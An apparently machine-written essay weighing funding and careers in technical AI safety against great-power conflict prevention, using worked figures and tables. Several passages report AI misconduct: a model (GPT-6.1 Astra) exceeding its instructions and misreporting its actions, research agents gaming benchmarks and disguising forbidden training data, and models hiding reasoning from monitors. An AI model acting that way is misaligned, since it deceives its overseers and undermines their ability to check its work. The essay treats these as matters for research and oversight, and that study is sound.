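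Researchers are better at fixing faults they know about than at finding new ones. An additional researcher would probably contribute more by looking for hidden faults, or by developing ways to monitor a model without reading its chain of thought, than by working on sycophancy, a known fault.

The effect of any one person is still small. Suppose that doubling the technical workforce would reduce a 5% risk of losing control of AI by a tenth, or 0.5 percentage points. If 600 people already do this work and returns are logarithmic, adding one person achieves about 0.24% of a doubling and lowers the risk by about 1 in 83,000. If the workforce is 3,000, the reduction is about 1 in 416,000. The one-tenth reduction from a doubling is an invented figure and could be much too high or too low.

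### Work that companies would pay for anyway

A grant achieves less if a company would have paid for the same work. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment also makes AI more useful, because customers want systems that do what they ask. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were commercial problems too, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

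Companies have weaker reasons to reduce catastrophic risks than to make AI more useful. A company that spends more on reducing these risks may fall behind its competitors. Customers notice better answers immediately, but a lower chance of disaster is hard to see. A company may also keep much of the profit from AI while other people suffer most of the harm if it goes wrong. Guest and colleagues therefore advise governments and foundations to favour research that reduces large-scale risks much more than it increases usefulness. Their examples include detecting unusual behaviour, discouraging systems from seeking unnecessary power, and creating small misaligned models to study.

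How much of a project a company would have done without a grant can matter more than the quality of the research. If a company would have done 80% of a $1 million project itself, funding that project adds only $200,000 of new work. If the company would have done 10% of a second $1 million project, funding that one adds $900,000. The first project would have to be more than 4.5 times as valuable per dollar to be the better choice.

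OpenAI describes a similar division in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The company says its own teams are well placed to do research that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It sees more need for outsiders in theoretical work, especially work that would still matter if today's methods stopped improving. OpenAI also funds some outside research, and gave £5.6 million to the UK government's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund.

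Philanthropists have a stronger case for funding independent scrutiny of the companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how a Redwood Research scientist and two colleagues from METR, another independent organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. The article warns that much of the next wave of funding for such work depends on the value of AI companies. That funding could therefore shrink if their shares fell.

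### Whether the field can use more money

Another grant may also do little if nobody is free to carry out or supervise the project. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main constraint is staff time. It has responded by simplifying approval. It recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

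In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient estimates that a new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he says, the money would usually not be granted for another year. The writer Scott Alexander doubted this, and named five organisations that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations could use more money productively but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, while others were waiting for its staff to assess them. An extra dollar for the first group would do less good than the average dollar already granted, but one for the second group might do just as much if someone had time to approve it.

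UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives some evidence that good proposals still go unfunded. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. OpenAI said its contribution would let the fund support more projects that had already passed expert review, which suggests money was at least one of the limits. Some of the 41 unfunded proposals may also have had serious flaws.

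The shortage of people could matter much more if AI companies' founders and foundations begin giving on a large scale. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) describes a scenario in which $6.84 billion becomes available for AI safety in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion responsibly. The unused money reaches about $20 billion by 2032, and the field cannot absorb a full year's funding until 2033. In this scenario, an extra dollar in 2028 would buy no extra research that year.

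PierreChuzeville presents this as a scenario rather than a forecast, and it may underestimate how fast the field can grow. Coefficient's expected commitments for 2026 already exceed the scenario's limit for 2028, although they cover a broader range of work and often include grants that last several years. Spending could also grow faster on research that uses AI agents, because it needs more computing power but fewer new staff.

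### When AI systems do the research

Automation could make some of today's human work much less valuable. Chen and colleagues gave AI agents an idea from an experienced researcher in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no measurable difference. Someone who spends a year fixing a well-measured fault may be doing work that agents could soon do for about a fortieth of the hourly cost.

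People still chose the faults and approved the benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks mattered because when agents optimised for only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A researcher who develops several good tests for a fault that nobody can measure yet would let every later agent work on that fault, and this contribution is more valuable when agents are cheap to run.

Agents also need supervision. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. Separately, Anthropic has found that teams of agents can produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

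The hardest parts of alignment research may be difficult to automate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even without trying to deceive anyone. Someone has to judge whether results on weaker models apply to a stronger one, and people are often bad at such judgements. If developers train agents on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model.

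Agents built from the same model may share a blind spot. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption that hides the fault, the chance that they all miss it is at least 1 in 20, and adding more tests based on that assumption would not bring it below that.

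In most sciences, later experiments expose mistaken assessments. But if developers deploy a powerful misaligned system because of such a mistake, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want researchers to find reliable ways to train agents for tasks whose results people are bad at judging. This work is valuable now because it has to be done before anyone relies on the agents.

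Automation may also speed up AI development more than it speeds up alignment. In the August study, five agents could test about 150 methods in two days because each method took about half an hour to train. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked for three days, the same agents would need 90 days to test 150 methods. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could fall behind because developers get faster feedback on whether a model has become more capable.

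### How safety research could backfire

Guest and colleagues describe four ways alignment work could increase the danger. It could speed up AI development, create a false sense of security, make a risky system just safe enough to release, or help an owner with bad intentions. The last is the problem of obedient AI controlled by a hostile state or a would-be dictator.

Safety work can speed up AI development by making AI more profitable, which gives companies more money to train the next model. Its discoveries can also contribute directly. For example, one group said research into the inner workings of models had inspired its method for handling longer texts. Warnings about AI can speed up development too, since concern about its dangers was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

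Guest and colleagues reply that many people already work full-time on making AI more capable, so an accidental discovery by safety researchers may add little to that progress. Researchers can limit especially sensitive findings to others who work on safety, although this makes the findings harder to check. Funders can ask applicants to explain why a project would reduce risk more than it would speed up development, and have outside experts challenge the answer.

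Methods that work only on current systems can create a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have benefited from Microsoft releasing its Bing chatbot in 2023 without using all the available alignment methods, because the chatbot's strange behaviour did little harm and alerted many people to the problem. They recommend outside audits and clear statements about whether a method is likely to work on more capable systems. The monitoring problems in Astra make that advice more urgent, because a company that relied only on the chain of thought could be too confident.

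They call the problem of a system that is just safe enough to release the "dangerous valley". It resembles risk compensation between rival states, but a single company can cause it. Suppose that releasing a system is worth 10 to its developer and 12 to society as a whole, including the developer. A catastrophe would cost the developer 50 and society 1,000:

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected value to developer | Developer's decision | Expected value to society |
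|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | Does not release | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | Releases | −88 |
| 1% | 9.5 | Releases | 2 |

In this example, research that lowers the risk from 30% to 10% makes society worse off, although lowering it to 1% makes society better off than it was at the start. The best remedy is to give a regulator the power to refuse a licence. The regulator would block the release at 10%, so the same research would do no harm. Companies may be more careful than the example assumes, as OpenAI was with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a competitor with a similar model might choose differently.

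Guest and colleagues still consider alignment work extremely valuable and think people can manage these problems. Their argument is a good reason to choose projects carefully and to fund audits and licensing as well, but a weak reason to stop funding technical research. If that funding stopped, companies would continue the profitable parts, and the work on catastrophic risk would suffer most.

### Whether there is enough time

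Those who favour technical work see it as the most direct way to reduce the largest risk. Most estimates of existential risk put AI above war, and OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour in its models. A new training method can also improve a system without an agreement between rival governments.

MIRI, which proposed a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, thinks researchers need far more time than they are likely to have. Some AI companies have moved partway towards that view. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes a report in which OpenAI doubts whether the industry can continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But OpenAI wants a slower pace, which is a much smaller step than a halt that could last decades.

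The disagreement depends on how far away a solution is. Suppose that systems powerful enough to escape human control will arrive in four years. The table gives the chance that researchers solve alignment first, if they need between 2 and 12 years at their present speed, or between 10 and 30, with every length in the range equally likely:

| What changes | 2 to 12 years needed | 10 to 30 years needed |
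|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0% |
| Research goes twice as fast | 60% | 0% |
| Dangerous systems arrive two years later | 40% | 0% |
| Dangerous systems arrive ten years later | 100% | 20% |
| Research goes twice as fast, with a ten-year delay | 100% | 90% |

If the solution is fairly close, doubling the speed of research helps more than a two-year delay. If it is far away, only a long delay helps, but faster research during that delay raises the chance of success from 20% to 90%. So even someone who prioritizes gaining time has a reason to fund technical work to make good use of that time.

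The case for technical work would be stronger if the methods from the August study still worked after months of further training, or on faults their developers had never seen. Researchers could also hide dangerous faults in models and check whether automated auditors found them without being told what to look for. If the auditors found nearly all of them, and kept doing so as the models became more capable, their assessment of a new system would be much more trustworthy.

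The case for gaining time would become stronger if the auditors found fewer of those faults in each new generation, if models began to hide their reasoning without being told to, or if companies found serious misalignment only after release despite spending much more on tests. It would become stronger still if a company released a model that had failed such a test.

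## From comparing the two to dividing effort between them

Easing tension between great powers reduces several dangers at once, while technical AI safety research addresses one. In his profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare lists five ways in which conflict between great powers could cause an existential catastrophe: conventional war, nuclear war, bioweapons, AI and future weapons. But he thinks reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing one specific risk, such as a biotech catastrophe, by the same amount. He therefore advises people to work on a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times as effective at preventing conflict.

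### The arithmetic behind "ten times harder"

Clare does not write out his calculation, but it probably runs as follows. Suppose the five risks are equally large and a year of work cuts any one of them by 10%. The same year of work would cut conflict by only 1%. If all five risks fall by the same percentage as conflict, the total gain is 5 × 1%, or 5% of one risk, half the gain from working directly on one risk. Someone would have to be twice as effective at preventing conflict to do equal good, or three times as effective if conflict were 15 times harder to reduce.

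This assumes that the five risks are the same size and that each depends entirely on conflict. Equal sizes fit Clare's low estimate of the direct risk from war, which gave each source about 0.005%, but many estimates put the risk from AI far above the rest.

The result changes a great deal if AI dominates. In the earlier worked example, the risk from AI was 10%, rivalry accounted for 3 points of it, and war added a direct risk of 1%. Suppose that this 1% comes in equal parts from the four sources other than AI. If conflict is ten times harder to reduce, its prevention compares with work on a specific risk as follows:

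| Size of the risks | Alternative | Good done by preventing conflict, relative to the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal risks, all due to conflict | Any one of them | 0.5 times |
| AI 10%, the others 0.25% each, all due to conflict | AI safety | 0.11 times |
| The same sizes, with 30% of the AI risk due to conflict | AI safety | 0.04 times |
| The same sizes, with 30% of the AI risk due to conflict | Preventing bioweapons | 1.6 times |

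In the third row, a person would have to be 25 times as effective at preventing conflict, rather than two or three times. In the fourth row, Clare's advice reverses, because the benefit through AI makes preventing conflict more valuable than work on a much smaller risk.

The figure of ten is also weakly supported. Clare calls the calculation very rough and says he could easily be wrong. He was comparing conflict with risks such as biotechnology, and alignment may be harder to make progress on than those. If it were five times harder, conflict would be only twice as hard to reduce as AI risk, and the factor of 25 would fall to five. He also thinks that some narrower problems within great-power conflict are easier to solve than the problem as a whole.

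### From a ranking to a split

A ranking can tell one person which field to join, but a government or a large foundation needs proportions. With logarithmic returns, effort should be proportional to scale times tractability. In the worked example, a 1% cut in AI risk removes 0.10 percentage points of existential risk and a 1% cut in rivalry removes 0.04. If the two cuts are equally hard to achieve, these numbers serve as the weights, and technical safety's share is

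0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.04) ≈ 71%

and conflict prevention gets 29%. Each field's share is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. If conflict is ten times harder to reduce, its weight falls to 0.004, and the split becomes 96% to 4%.

A funder who is unsure how hard conflict is to reduce can use the average weight. Someone who assigns both cases equal probability would use 0.022 for conflict prevention, which gives a split of 82% to 18%.

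However, Clare's judgement may not belong in this formula. The 96–4 split assumes that doubling the effort on conflict would achieve a tenth as much, proportionally, as doubling the effort on AI. Clare was giving career advice, so he was more likely thinking of what one more person could achieve, which already depends on how crowded each field is.

Suppose conflict prevention has 22 people for every technical AI safety worker, the highest ratio in the earlier headcount. If doubling either field cut its risk by the same proportion, one more person would achieve a 22nd as much in conflict prevention as in AI safety. If that person instead achieves a tenth as much, the risk of conflict must be 2.2 times easier to reduce per doubling of effort than AI risk. Conflict prevention then has a weight of 0.088, and the best split is 53% for AI safety and 47% for conflict prevention. With a headcount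 ratio of 2.2 to one, the same reasoning gives 92% for AI safety and 8% for conflict prevention.

Clare's single judgement can therefore support giving conflict prevention anything from 4% to 47% of all effort. In each case, the next recruit should still choose AI safety, because conflict prevention already has more than its share of people. His figure is therefore much more useful for choosing a career than for deciding how to divide the world's effort.

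### Where the next dollar goes

The formula divides all the effort in both fields, including what other people already provide. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) explains how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, applied this principle to global health by funding the areas where a dollar did the most good until the best remaining opportunities in each area were about equally good.

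She illustrates this with a grantmaker who can treat malaria in sub-Saharan Africa or childhood cancer in the United States. Malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in the region in 2019, while cancer killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. Preventive malaria drugs cost $5 to $6.50 per child each year. The grantmaker would start with malaria and turn to cancer only once the cheapest ways to save children from malaria had run out. Oehlsen adds that no existing foundation is rich enough to reach that point.

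The same reasoning can show where new money for AI safety and conflict prevention should go. If the two are equally tractable, technical safety should have 2.5 times as much money as conflict prevention. If conflict is ten times harder to reduce, it should have 25 times as much. The table starts from the spending figures given earlier, with private nuclear grants standing in for conflict prevention:

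| Existing money counted | Equally tractable | Conflict ten times harder |
|---|---|---|
| $351 million for AI safety, $47 million for nuclear issues | Next $93 million to conflict prevention | Next $824 million to AI safety |
| $1 billion for AI safety, $47 million for nuclear issues | Next $353 million to conflict prevention | Next $175 million to AI safety |
| $351 million for AI safety, $47 million plus an assumed $4 billion of government money for nuclear issues | Next $9.8 billion to AI safety | Next $101 billion to AI safety |

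A donor can therefore accept the 71–29 split and still give everything to conflict prevention for now. Counting government money reverses that advice, even though the ideal split stays the same. The last row overstates the gap because it leaves out what governments and companies spend on AI safety.

In any case, AI safety has too few people to use $9.8 billion soon. An essay on the blog The Counterfactual estimates that the whole field has between 30 and 60 grantmakers. It proposes spending billions on advocacy for AI governance instead, through media campaigns and lobbying, arguing that companies can ignore safety research unless laws require them to use it. The essay offers little evidence that such campaigns would produce good laws, but it is right that a donor with billions has options besides preventing great-power war and technical AI safety.

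The method also needs a common unit. Open Philanthropy could convert longer lives and higher incomes into one measure of benefit. There is no agreed way to do the same for a slightly lower chance of war and a better-behaved AI model. The portfolio that Oehlsen describes also excludes global catastrophic risks.

### Why other return curves give other splits

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt gives the main argument for logarithmic returns. He considers fields with many different problems, each of which needs solving only once. If people solve the easiest problems first, and the problems vary enormously in difficulty, each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. The history of science gives this argument some support. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that the number of first-rate discoveries grew steadily while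 the resources devoted to science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern.

Technical safety fits this description fairly well, since a researcher who finds a better training method can publish it for everyone to use. Conflict prevention fits less well because much of it is maintenance. Governments have to staff a hotline every year, and officials who learned to trust each other eventually retire. Halving the budget could therefore lose much more than the last doubling gained.

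The pattern also tends to fail early and late in a field's life. Cotton-Barratt cites a study that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but closer to square-root returns in new ones. If AI safety still has square-root returns and conflict prevention has logarithmic ones, quadrupling the money for AI safety would justify only doubling the money for conflict prevention. AI safety's share would then grow as total funding grew.

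More generally, suppose the value of the next dollar falls in proportion to *R*^−η, where *R* is the money already spent. The best ratio between two fields with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ is

*R*₁ ÷ *R*₂ = (*w*₁ ÷ *w*₂)^(1/η)

Logarithmic returns are the case where η is 1. The post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 used an η of 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell. The choice matters a great deal here:

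| η | AI safety and conflict prevention, equally tractable | Conflict ten times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 92% and 8% | Over 99.9% and under 0.1% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 86% and 14% | 99.8% and 0.2% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 71% and 29% | 96% and 4% |
| 2 | 61% and 39% | 83% and 17% |

When η is low, a field has many opportunities of similar quality. A funder can keep spending there without returns falling much, so nearly all the money goes to the better field. When η is high, a few projects are far better than the rest, so it is worth funding the best ones in each field and then stopping.

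Nobody has measured η or the tractability weights for either field. Cotton-Barratt shows how one might do so in medicine. If research funding grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in funding adds about 0.6 months. There is no such record of progress against great-power war or loss of control.

### When humanity has to avoid both catastrophes

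Adding risks together works only while they are small. If humanity has to avoid both an AI catastrophe, with probability *a*, and a catastrophic war, with probability *w*, and the two are independent, its chance of survival is

*P* = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

Each point taken off the risk of war then raises the chance of survival by only 1 − *a* points. This matters most to people who think the AI risk is very high. Suppose it is 80% and the risk from war is 10%:

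| | War risk 10% | War risk halved to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk 80% | 18% survival | 19% survival |
| AI risk halved to 40% | 54% survival | 57% survival |

Halving the risk of war adds one point if nobody has reduced the AI risk, but three if someone has halved it. Economists call two efforts complementary when success in one makes the other more valuable.

Complementarity here favours putting more effort into the larger danger rather than dividing it evenly. Cutting the AI risk by 1%, from 80% to 79.2%, adds 0.72 points to the chance of survival, while cutting the war risk by 1%, from 10% to 9.9%, adds 0.02 points. The first cut is worth 36 times as much as the second, although the AI risk is only eight times as large. When the risks are 10% and 1%, the product formula changes the comparison by only about a tenth.

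The link between rivalry and AI works in the opposite direction. Call *s* the share of AI risk that exists because of rivalry. A small percentage cut in rivalry raises the chance of survival in proportion to

*s* × *a* × (1 − *w*) + *w* × (1 − *a*)

As safety research lowers *a*, the first term shrinks because diplomats have less AI risk to remove. The second grows because the world is more likely to survive long enough to benefit from peace. The total grows only if *w* is greater than *s* × (1 − *w*). With a war risk of 1%, *s* would have to be below about 1%, far less than the 30% in the worked example. So unless rivalry has almost no effect on AI risk, progress in safety research makes further conflict prevention less valuable. People who think war is a large direct threat and rivalry a small cause of AI risk have the best reason to call the two kinds of work complementary.

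*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes how a high risk of extinction can also weaken people's motive to prevent it. If extinction looks likely, people give the distant future less weight in their plans and invest less in protecting it. The paper recommends institutions designed around long-term interests, including binding treaties on weapons and international coordination on AI safety.

Catastrophes that leave survivors can have the opposite effect on each other. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider two disasters that would each halve people's consumption. People would give up 33% of their consumption to avert one if it were the only threat, but 40% if the other were also coming. The second disaster would make them poorer, so each thing they kept would matter more to them. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) similarly find that the threat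 of economic disasters raises what people would pay to avert a deadly pandemic.

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would therefore reduce the value of having prevented a war, while one that left people poor could increase it. Martin and Pindyck also find that people would give up only 60% of their consumption to avert both disasters, not 80%. If averting each cost 35%, it would be best to avert exactly one. This result applies to policies that cost a large share of the economy, as a decades-long halt to AI development might, but not to a $1 million grant.

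### Slow careers and short openings

Timing can matter as much as tractability. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to influence US foreign policy to build expertise and a network first and use their influence later in their careers. Dangerous AI systems might arrive before then.

Suppose a student needs two years of training to do useful safety research, or eight to gain some influence over foreign policy, and that each year there is a 15% chance that it becomes too late to prevent a loss of control over AI. The chance that there is still time is 72% (0.85²) when the researcher starts work and 27% (0.85⁸) when the policy specialist gains influence. The longer delay divides the policy career's value for reducing AI risk by 2.7, relative to the research career. If the yearly chance is 5%, it divides that value by only 1.4.

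This argument is weaker than it looks. It does not apply to the risk of a war unrelated to AI. AI agents may also take over much of what the student is learning to do in those two years. The argument also counts against training new diplomats much more than against funding experienced ones, since a foundation can hire a retired ambassador this year.

Political openings are a reason to fund diplomatic work quickly. Suppose a well-drafted list of reportable incidents for the new US–China channel has a 5% chance of adoption while officials are still working out the rules, and a 0.5% chance afterwards. If officials settle the rules within a year, waiting that long would lose nine-tenths of the project's expected value. Delaying a technical safety grant by a year usually loses far less of its value.

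A funder who thinks conflict prevention deserves only 4% of the budget over a decade could reasonably spend much of that money in one year. The difficulty is having people ready, because drafting the list takes someone who already understands both AI agents and crisis channels. A funder who supports such people only during openings will probably not find them when the next opening comes.

### Fit, moral doubt and spreading money

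Personal fit could outweigh even the factor of 25 for some people, if 80,000 Hours is right that the best role for someone can be 100 times as valuable as another. The case is strongest for people who already have a rare position or skill. Clare highlights American foreign policy experts who know a lot about China or speak Mandarin. He also points out that managers of government programmes can do a lot of good through small improvements to large budgets. A manager who made a $90 million programme 2% more effective would add the equivalent of $1.8 million a year, which few people could match by starting again as a junior programmer.

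Personal fit can also count against conflict prevention. Clare thinks the field has a greater shortage of people who can put policies into practice than of researchers, so a gifted scholar who dislikes bureaucracy might do less good there than the size of the problem suggests.

One reason to support both fields applies to large funders but not to individuals. A donor with $10,000 cannot noticeably change the value of the next dollar in either field, so splitting the gift only moves part of it to the option the donor thinks is worse. A funder with $200 million can change that value. Using the first row of the spending table and assuming equal tractability, that funder should give the first $93 million to conflict prevention, then split the remaining $107 million, with 71% going to AI safety and 29% to conflict prevention. In total, conflict prevention would receive about $124 million and AI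 safety about $76 million.

Uncertainty about ethics gives large funders another reason to spread their money. Coefficient Giving lists "worldview diversification" among the concepts essential to its grantmaking. The term means setting aside part of the budget for each of several moral outlooks, instead of spending it all on the one with the highest stakes.

For example, a funder might allocate half its budget by existential risk alone and half by expected deaths among people now alive. AI safety would get 71% of the first half and conflict prevention 29%. For the second half, the superforecasters' estimates implied about 58 million expected deaths from AI and 69 million from nuclear weapons, so AI safety would get 46%. Across the whole budget, AI safety would get about 59% and conflict prevention 41%. If conflict is ten times harder to reduce, the same method gives AI safety 93% and conflict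 prevention 7%. Tractability therefore changes the answer more than this moral disagreement does, and better evidence about what works would help the funder more than further argument about whose lives count.

### Work that serves both ends

Some projects reduce both dangers, so funding them may avoid the need to choose. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) gives this idea some support. Its allocation model for emergency planners in Iowa often selected highly effective projects that reduced several hazards at once. When the researchers assumed that projects worked less well, the model selected more of the cheap ones that covered multiple hazards. But a planner can judge how well a flood defence works much more reliably than a foundation can judge a dialogue with China, and even in Iowa the researchers wanted better measures of effectiveness.

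Kempkey and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI and war. They identify five conditions that recur across their routes to catastrophe:

- the quality of the information leaders receive
- the time they have to decide
- how threatened great powers feel
- how widely AI capabilities spread
- the erosion of international norms

They argue that such shared conditions deserve priority, other things being equal, but other things may well not be equal. International tension also affects many risks, but Clare advises most people to work on something else because tension is so hard to reduce.

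Suppose a joint project achieves a fraction *f* of what a pure safety project would do for AI risk and the same fraction of what a pure diplomatic project would do for rivalry. With the weights in the worked example, it is worth *f* × 0.14, compared with 0.10 for the pure safety project, so it is the better choice only if *f* is above 71%. If conflict is ten times harder to reduce, *f* has to be above 96%. A project that does half of each job is worse than pure safety work in both cases.

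Joint work can still be the better choice when few people do it and its best opportunities remain open, or when a job requires both fields. The case for it is strongest when both conditions hold.

To verify an AI agreement, an inspector has to find out how much computation a data centre has performed, and ideally whether it trained a new model or ran an old one, without copying secrets. This would require engineers to build tools that both governments trust and diplomats to negotiate access. Working verification would ease the commitment problem and let both states wait for better safety methods.

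One objection to verification research is that no agreement exists to verify, but good tools could make one more likely. Suppose they would raise the chance of an agreement from 10% to 12%, and that an agreement would remove 3 percentage points of existential risk. The tools would then remove 0.06 points. If doubling the 600-person technical workforce would cut a 10% AI risk by a tenth, as in the earlier example, a 0.06-point reduction would take about 25 extra researchers. Verification research would therefore be the better use of effort if fewer than 25 people could build the tools. All these inputs are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumed rise from 10% to 12%. But a treaty negotiation may not last long enough for engineers to start from nothing, which favours beginning early.

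**Shared incident reporting.** When an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, someone has to notice it, work out whose it is and stop it. Kempkey and colleagues call these the problems of observability, attribution and intervention, and think war could make all three harder. An agent's records help with attribution only if the other government receives and believes them, so the engineering and the diplomacy depend on each other. Shared reporting would probably take the least effort to begin of any joint project, because a small team can draft the rules. It would do little against a system that hid its actions from its own developers, so it cannot replace alignment research.

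**Reliable military AI.** Clare considers making military AI safer one of the more promising specific problems to work on. AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations, and armed forces may feel pressure to use them to help control nuclear weapons. Better testing could prevent an accident that would start a war, and some of the methods might also help make civilian systems safer.

The case for donor money is weaker here than for verification, because armies already want weapons that work and can pay for them. A more reliable weapon is also more usable, which could make leaders readier to fight. Outside funders may help most by reducing how much speed and capability an army must give up for safety. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the pressure to deploy poorly aligned systems in wartime depends on the size of this tradeoff. A method that made a system safer without slowing it down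 would ease that pressure, and armies might adopt it without a treaty.

**People trained in both fields.** 80,000 Hours says that anyone hoping to prevent great-power war will probably need to combine foreign policy with another speciality, such as AI or nuclear security. A diplomat and an engineer working together can do much of the same work, so training in both fields is most valuable when only one person can be present, for instance when an official has a few minutes to decide whether an intrusion was deliberate.

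Training a student in both subjects could take a decade. Teaching officials who already hold such posts how AI agents fail would take months.
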